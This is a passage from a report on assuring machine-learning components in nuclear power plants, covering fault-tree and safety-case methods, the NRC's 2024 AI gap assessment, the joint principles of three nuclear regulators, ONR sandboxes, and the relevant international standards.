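
If the plant uses four cameras that run the same model, the analysis also has to show which failures they share. Idaho National Laboratory's RESHA method combines STPA with a fault tree. The analyst maps the redundant hardware, builds a tree of its failures, adds the unsafe commands, and marks those that identical units share. A computer then searches the tree for single events that would make the whole system fail, and the analyst looks for their causes.

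Bao and colleagues applied RESHA to a four-division system that starts emergency equipment, modelled on the Korean APR-1400 reactor design. They identified 82 commands. Without the diverse protection system and the operators' manual controls, any one of 13 events could stop the system from working, and nine of these were shared software failures. With those backups, only one such event remained, a shared hardware failure in the modules that pass commands to the equipment.

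The study assumed that units with the same function were identical. It assigned no probabilities, so it shows where a diverse backup matters but not how often the plant would need one. For the four cameras, the tree would include a fire that the shared model cannot recognise.

### Joining the evidence in a safety case

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe for a particular use in a particular place. Engineers often draw it as a tree, with the main claim at the top, smaller claims below it and evidence at the bottom. They state their assumptions beside the claims, so an assessor can challenge them.

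AMLAS, the method that Paterson and colleagues developed at the University of York, provides ready-made branches for a trained model. In its six stages, developers define what the component must do, turn that into measurable requirements, and cover the data, the training, the verification and the installation in the full system. For the fire watch, the main claim might be that the camera raises an alarm within two minutes of visible flames. The developers would turn that into a required detection rate for flames of a given size and distance, and attach the data checks and test results as evidence.

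Developers can easily make a mistake when turning a safety requirement into a measurable one, as the York example shows. The car has to detect a stop sign in 95% of the frames in which one is within 80 metres. Paterson and colleagues turn this and two related requirements into a mean average precision of at least 0.90, a score that combines the share of signs found with the share of detections that are correct. A detector that finds 93% of the signs, places them perfectly and never raises a false detection scores about 0.93, so it passes even though it misses 7% of the signs and the original requirement allows only 5%. The method tells developers to check the chosen score against the original requirements, which should catch the mistake.

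Paterson and colleagues report that developers have applied AMLAS in healthcare, cars and aerospace. In the British nuclear industry, Adelard wrote example safety cases for a 2023 research project on AI that ONR helped to fund. The company now recommends analysing the whole system before the AI component. AMLAS relies on this analysis being done well, because it assumes that the component's safety requirements are already correct. It also focuses on models trained in advance on labelled examples, so it is a poor fit for a controller that learned by trial and error.

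A more general weakness of safety cases is that their authors want them to succeed and may look mainly for supporting evidence. Assurance 2.0, which Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby introduced in 2020, is meant to correct this by requiring authors to record defeaters, which are reasons a claim might be false. For the fire watch, a defeater might be that all the test fires burned in well-lit rooms. The authors have to answer each defeater or explain why the remaining doubt is acceptable. They can still overlook one, so an assessor should write an independent list before reading theirs.

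In 2024 Bloomfield and Rushby argued that nobody can understand a learned component as fully as a critical system requires. They would trust it as little as possible and guard it with simpler systems, though they accept that some of those systems also need machine learning to perceive their surroundings. ONR is similarly cautious about using machine learning to assess whether plant structures are sound. According to the trade magazine Operations Engineer, ONR considers such models difficult to use as a main argument for the equipment most important to safety, although they may provide supporting insight.

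For the fire watch, this would mean basing the safety case mainly on the thermal camera and the person who takes over if the system fails. But both could miss a cable smouldering inside a metal cabinet while the camera system appears to be working. If only the model can detect the smoke in time, the safety case has to rely on the model for that fire, and the assessor needs test results for smouldering cables in particular.

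## What do regulators and standards require?

The amount of this evidence a plant must produce depends on its national regulator and on each document's legal weight. In the United States, the NRC's regulations, including the General Design Criteria, bind the plants they apply to. Its regulatory guides describe ways of meeting those regulations that NRC staff will accept, but applicants may propose others. British law mostly sets the goal of reducing risks as low as reasonably practicable and leaves each operator to show how it has done so. International standards are voluntary unless a law, licence or contract makes them binding. Most of what the nuclear regulators have published about machine learning is research or advice.

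### The American gap assessment

In June 2023 the NRC began checking whether its rules leave room for AI. The Southwest Research Institute, a contract research organisation, did the work, and the NRC published the result in October 2024 as *Regulatory Framework Gap Assessment for the Use of Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Applications*. The analysts started with the regulatory guides, of which there are more than 500, because these are often more detailed than the regulations. They then searched the regulations for conflicts related to the gaps they had found. According to the trade magazine Nuclear Engineering International, they asked three questions:

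- Could someone use AI within the scope of the guide?
- Is the guide flexible enough to allow it?
- Does the guide give enough help to evaluate it?

They found potential gaps in 71 guides, or about 14% of the total at most, and sorted them into eight categories.

| Category | What the guides assume or leave out |
|---|---|
| Implied manual actions | A person takes an action that an AI system could take |
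| Special computations | How to evaluate a calculation made by a trained model |
| Testing before and during first start-up | Tests of AI systems, including malfunctions, fail-safe design and cybersecurity |
| Habitable control rooms | Operators need clean air and low radiation, but a fully autonomous plant might only have equipment to protect |
| Periodic testing, monitoring and reporting | A person carries out the check (this category has the most guides) |
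| Software for safety-related uses | The guides suit software in general but may need a supplement for AI |
| Radiation safety | Certified professionals do work that a language model might support |
| Training and human factors | Whether operators should still train on controls that AI normally works, and when AI should hand control back |

The camera that reads control-room gauges would fall under periodic testing. A guide written for a technician comparing four readings may not rule out using a model instead, but it doesn't help determine whether the model compares them well enough.

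The regulations caused fewer problems than the guides. Most state what must be done without saying that a person must do it, and they rarely prescribe a method of calculation. The exceptions are the rules on emergency core cooling and fracture toughness (a material's resistance to cracking), which call for physics-based models. Grosvenor and colleagues cite the same assessment for a much broader expectation, that models in any role that matters to safety should be physics-based, but the magazine's account supports only those two cases.

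The NRC summarises the assessment as finding the framework "generally sufficient", though clarification or more guidance may help in some areas. This conclusion mainly answers the first two questions, about whether the rules permit AI. The answer to the third question was often no, and the analysts considered the guidance generally insufficient for calculations made with AI. A plant can therefore take the conclusion as permission to apply, but the conclusion doesn't specify how many test fires a detector has to find.

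The analysts also suggested that new guidance cover fail-safe designs, which should detect inputs very different from the training data, detect anomalous outputs, and stop errors from spreading. Out-of-distribution monitors such as DARE attempt the first of these. One standard check on a model's calculations, the analysts write, is to confirm that its error on data kept out of training is similar to its error in training. That check is weak if all the data come from one simulation, and it could not have exposed the much larger errors that the neutron-flux network at PUR-1 made against real measurements.

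### From gaps to guidance

The assessment came with six recommendations. Four were to write guidance on data quality, on testing for rare events, on fail-safe design and fault detection in safety systems, and on testing and documenting predictions. The other two were to study the work of other federal agencies and to run a pilot programme on a technology the industry is likely to use. When NRC staff presented the findings at a workshop in September 2024, companies asked for regulatory sandboxes, in which a regulator and a developer work through a realistic application before anyone applies for approval. In *Summary of the September 17, 2024, Public Workshop on Artificial Intelligence*, Lamb records the request and names the Food and Drug Administration and the Federal Aviation Administration as agencies the NRC might learn from.

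An NRC working group then considered nine ways to respond. Dennis (2025), in *AI Regulatory Gap Analysis Working Group*, lists which ones it preferred.

| Preferred | Less desirable |
|---|---|
| A technical report in the NRC's NUREG series | Revising the regulatory guides one by one |
| A research information letter | Relying on consensus standards for AI |
| Interim staff guidance | Changing nothing |
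| A desk guide for NRC staff | Writing new regulations |
| One regulatory guide covering all uses of AI | |

The group rejected both writing new regulations and changing nothing. It recommended that each technical area choose the form of guidance that suits it, starting with near-term uses such as online monitoring of equipment. This should produce useful guidance sooner than writing a single guide for everything. But a component like the fire-watch camera involves software, periodic testing, cybersecurity and training, so its developer might have to piece together several documents written at different times.

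Dennis acknowledges that without guidance, neither the applicant nor the reviewer can easily judge whether an application is complete. For now, he recommends meeting and sharing drafts before the application is submitted, and he points to earlier NRC evaluations of machine learning as a starting point.

The first trial concerns condition monitoring, in which a model is used to detect early signs of equipment failure. Argonne and Sandia national laboratories worked through an example with the NRC in a tabletop exercise, and the team presented a draft report in March 2026, according to the agenda in NRC's *Data Science and Artificial Intelligence Regulatory Applications Workshops*. In May the agency met reactor designers and vendors to gather information that would support research and guidance "as needed" (NRC's *Public Meeting on Condition Monitoring* (2026)). Condition monitoring is a sensible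 starting point because a person can usually check the model's warning before anyone acts on it, but for the same reason it will reveal little about how to assess a model that moves a control rod.

The NRC's web page on its preparations for AI, last reviewed on 5 November 2026, describes the gap assessment as a foundation for possible updates to guidance and mentions no rule or regulatory guide specific to AI. An applicant using a machine-learning component therefore still has to use the general requirements for digital systems, including Branch Technical Position 7-19 on shared software faults.

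That page uses the term "super intelligence" where readers might expect "artificial intelligence". Executive Order 14434, of 29 September 2026, introduced the new term, and the agency is updating its pages to match. The NRC's *Artificial Intelligence* page explains that both terms refer to the same technologies unless it indicates otherwise. The new term covers, for example, a program that sorts event reports by topic. It does not mean that the NRC is reviewing systems more intelligent than people, and it changes no technical requirement.

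### The principles of three regulators

In September 2024 the NRC, the British regulator ONR and the Canadian Nuclear Safety Commission (CNSC) jointly published a set of principles, *Considerations for Developing Artificial Intelligence Systems in Nuclear Applications*. According to its disclaimer, the paper is neither a requirement nor guidance in any of the three countries. If one regulator accepts a use of AI, the others may still carry out their own assessment.

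The paper sorts uses of AI by how much a failure would matter and how much autonomy the system has. A tool that helps engineers design a safety system can cause serious harm, but the engineers have time to check its output. A control or protection algorithm can cause the same harm but leaves too little time for anyone to check its output, so either the AI must work properly or something more robust must limit the damage. Less important systems can also affect safety indirectly. In the paper's example, an AI system recommends less maintenance on a turbine. The turbine then trips more often, which trips the reactor more often and puts unnecessary demands on its protection system.

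For the design of the system, the regulators' main advice is to use the simplest technology that will do the job, and to place simple technology alongside AI where AI is worth having. They develop this in three ways:

- **System boundaries.** Conventional equipment limits what goes into the AI and what comes out. If every output that the limits allow is safe, the plant can rely on the limits instead of on the model.
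- **Monitoring.** The plant watches both the model's performance and the physical process. Tight boundaries reduce how much there is to monitor.
- **Modular design.** Several small modules, each with a clear function, make it easier to trace a fault and keep it from spreading than one large model does.

In the heated coolant loop, the heater's limiter is a boundary and the thermometer with its switching point is a monitor. Both are conventional, so the plant can apply existing standards to them in full. The fixed rules in Purdue's proposed microreactor controller are also a boundary because they narrow the list of actions before a trained model chooses among them.

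Limits on single outputs are not always enough. Each valve position may be safe by itself, but a rapid series of movements may be unsafe, or two valves closing together may cut off the flow. Engineers then also have to limit combinations and rates of change, which requires the same kind of analysis as the Simplex architecture.

The regulators warn that modules do not transfer easily from one setting to another. In their example, a plant trained a fire-detection model for an auxiliary building and now wants to use it in a room with safety-related equipment. The lighting, machinery and likely fires may differ, so the plant has to reconsider the model's limitations and performance there.

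Statistical testing can estimate the failure probability of a network with fixed weights, unless that probability is very low. The paper's claim that no method exists to quantify the failure probability of an AI component is therefore too strong. Its conclusion that confidence may have to come from the architecture instead still holds for the most demanding functions, where nobody could run enough tests.

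The paper also allows for exceptions. Where a robot replaces a person handling hazardous material in a glove box, the reduction in radiation dose may outweigh a small risk that the robot damages the containment. The regulators expect that AI would be very hard to justify where the consequences of failure are very high and no conventional system can prevent them.

### The British approach

British law doesn't prescribe a design, so ONR had fewer explicit obstacles to look for. It asked Adelard whether the Safety Assessment Principles, which guide ONR's inspectors, would work for machine learning. ONR's *The Impact of AI/ML on Nuclear Regulation* (2021) found the principles strong but said the more detailed guidance beneath them would need interpretation.

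ONR, for example, takes a "two-legged" approach to safety software. The first leg is production excellence, which requires evidence that the developers worked to a high standard from the specification to the final tests. The second is independent confidence-building, in which people outside the development team examine the finished product, for example by statistical testing. A trained model fits the second leg fairly well, since testers can run it on new cases without understanding its weights. Production excellence is harder to show without a specification for the network's parts.

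Adelard's *Route Map for regulating and deploying AI/ML systems* (2026) suggests replacing the two legs with more detailed claims, each with its own argument and evidence. It also proposes introducing AI in stages, starting with systems that cannot affect safety functions. The next stages would cover systems whose errors conventional monitors can reliably contain, then systems that are harder to monitor but have tolerable failures, and finally a few safety-critical uses. Adelard rates risk partly by whether a monitor could detect the failure, so a failure in a safety-critical function counts as medium risk if it is detectable and high risk if it is not.

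Surprisingly, Adelard lists a learned trip function among the systems that monitors can contain, provided that a conventional system or an operator backs it up. A conventional backup could justify including it if the backup can trip the plant without the model, but an operator could not justify it for a reactor trip that must happen within a second.

Adelard's cautious timetable allows one to five years for work leading to the first low-integrity systems and three to ten years for critical ones, such as AI in control rooms. Five years after its first study, Adelard judged that the industry was still near the start of the opening phase, which is research into the gaps.

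ONR has also run the kind of sandbox that American companies asked for. After a pilot in 2023, it brought together ten partners for seven months to examine two uses of image recognition (ONR, *Regulatory sandboxing*, 2026).

In one example, a model examines radiographs of welds for defects. A radiographer reviews every film in which the model finds a defect that needs action, but only a sample of the films it clears. The target is the current industry standard, which is to detect at least 90% of the defects that need action, with 95% confidence. A model could meet it by finding all of 29 representative defects. A model that meets the target could still miss one defect in ten. If the radiographer checked one cleared film in 20, nearly all of the missed defects would remain in the plant unless another inspection found them.

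The other use is the handling of radioactive waste. One model estimates how runny a sludge is from video of falling drops, and advises an operator how full to fill a container. Another picks out particular items for sorting, and a conventional gamma detector then checks their radioactivity. The sorting model currently detects about 80% of the items, while the manual process it would replace has sent none to the wrong place. The gamma detector checks only the items the model identifies, so the developers need another safeguard for those the model misses.

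ONR found no fundamental reason why either concept would be incompatible with British regulation, but its report is not a formal regulatory position, and approval would depend on the detailed design. The report says that an operator who buys a model from a contractor remains legally responsible for it. It recommends starting with stricter controls and relaxing them as the operator gains experience. This approach suits waste sorting, where staff can count mistakes every day, but a trip function might run for years without providing such experience.

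The International Atomic Energy Agency has published a broad introduction to deploying AI in nuclear power that covers data, explainability and the human interface. According to ONR, a further document on safety and security was in preparation in April 2026. The NRC is also writing a paper with French and German experts, but it covers regulators' own use of language processing, such as for classifying event reports.

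### What the standards ask for

The nuclear standards deal with software in general. IEC 61513, from the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), covers whole control systems. IEC 60880 covers software for the functions most important to safety, and IEC 62138 covers software for less important ones. All three take a similar approach to IEC 61508, the general functional safety standard. American plants mainly use standards from the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers, such as IEEE 603, which builds on the single-failure criterion.

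None of these gives a developer a method for assuring trained weights. The 2010 edition of IEC 61508 mentions AI only as a technique for correcting faults, and advises against that technique at all but the lowest of its four safety levels. This advice concerns software that changes its response to a fault while running, not a classifier with fixed weights, so some developers go beyond the text when they read it as a ban on machine learning.

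Other documents address learned components directly. ISO/IEC TR 5469, published in 2024, is a technical report, so it contains no requirements. It classifies AI in two ways, by whether existing safety methods can assure it and by how it is used. A learned controller behind an independent trip system would be in the usage group that performs no safety function but can affect one indirectly, for example by causing more trips. The standards bodies planned a successor, TS 22440, to turn this material into requirements.

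Carmakers have ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024. In aviation, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) issued guidance in 2024 for machine-learning systems that assist people or work with them, and in November 2025 it proposed more detailed specifications for consultation.

| Document | Standing | What it asks of a learned component | What it asks of the system around it |
|---|---|---|---|
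| IEC 61513, 60880 and 62138 | Nuclear standards | Nothing specific to learning; software needs requirements, verification and controlled development | Classification by importance to safety; defences against common cause failure |
| IEC 61508 | General standard | The same, with stricter methods at higher safety levels | Safety functions with a stated reliability target |
| ISO/IEC TR 5469 | Technical report, no requirements | A judgement on whether known methods can assure it | Conventional supervision, limits on outputs, or a backup |
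| ISO/PAS 8800 | Specification for road vehicles | Safety requirements for the model and its data, with an argument that it meets them | Measures to contain wrong outputs; monitoring in service |
| EASA guidance | Guidance for aircraft | "Learning assurance", a controlled process for data, training and verification | A safety assessment of the whole system; a defined role for people |

Unlike the nuclear standards, the newer documents treat training data as part of the design. But ISO/PAS 8800 alone is not enough for a nuclear plant. Carmakers can collect data from millions of kilometres of ordinary driving, whereas data on serious reactor accidents comes almost entirely from simulation. In 2024 the three nuclear regulators thought consensus standards for AI in nuclear plants were unlikely to arrive soon. They recommended starting from the existing nuclear standards and doing a gap analysis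 for each application.

### Do the existing rules suffice?

Some argue that good rules do not depend on the technology. The General Design Criteria require a protection system to survive any single failure and to keep working if the control system malfunctions, whatever technology either system uses. Nextgov's *Nuclear Regulatory Commission to examine more nuanced requirements for AI* (2025) quotes an NRC data scientist who called the regulations "fairly flexible enough to adapt". The Nuclear Energy Institute also wants a flexible framework. A detailed rule about neural networks might be out of date before any plant used it, and could discourage a design safer than the one the rule was written for.

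The opposing argument is that the rules only appear neutral, because reviewers expect to trace each requirement through the design to a piece of code and a test. For the fire detector, they can trace no further than "report a fire", because nothing in the weights corresponds to a more detailed requirement. Adelard treats this lack of a detailed specification as one of the main obstacles to assurance, and the three regulators say that existing standards and guidance "were not written with AI technologies in mind".

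How well the existing rules cover a learned component depends on its role in the plant. If a learned controller sits behind a conventional protection system, safety depends mostly on equipment that the rules cover well. The plant still has to show that the controller cannot interfere with the protection system or force it to act too often, but these are familiar questions. A learned trip function with no conventional equivalent would need evidence about the model itself, and the rules require that evidence to be adequate without specifying what would be adequate.

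Flexibility also creates uncertainty for the applicant. The developer of a fire-watch camera has to propose how many test fires are enough, which ones are representative and how many misses are acceptable, then persuade a reviewer who has no agreed figures either. The next plant may have to repeat the discussion with someone who expects different answers. A short guide to test evidence would remove much of that uncertainty without changing the regulations.
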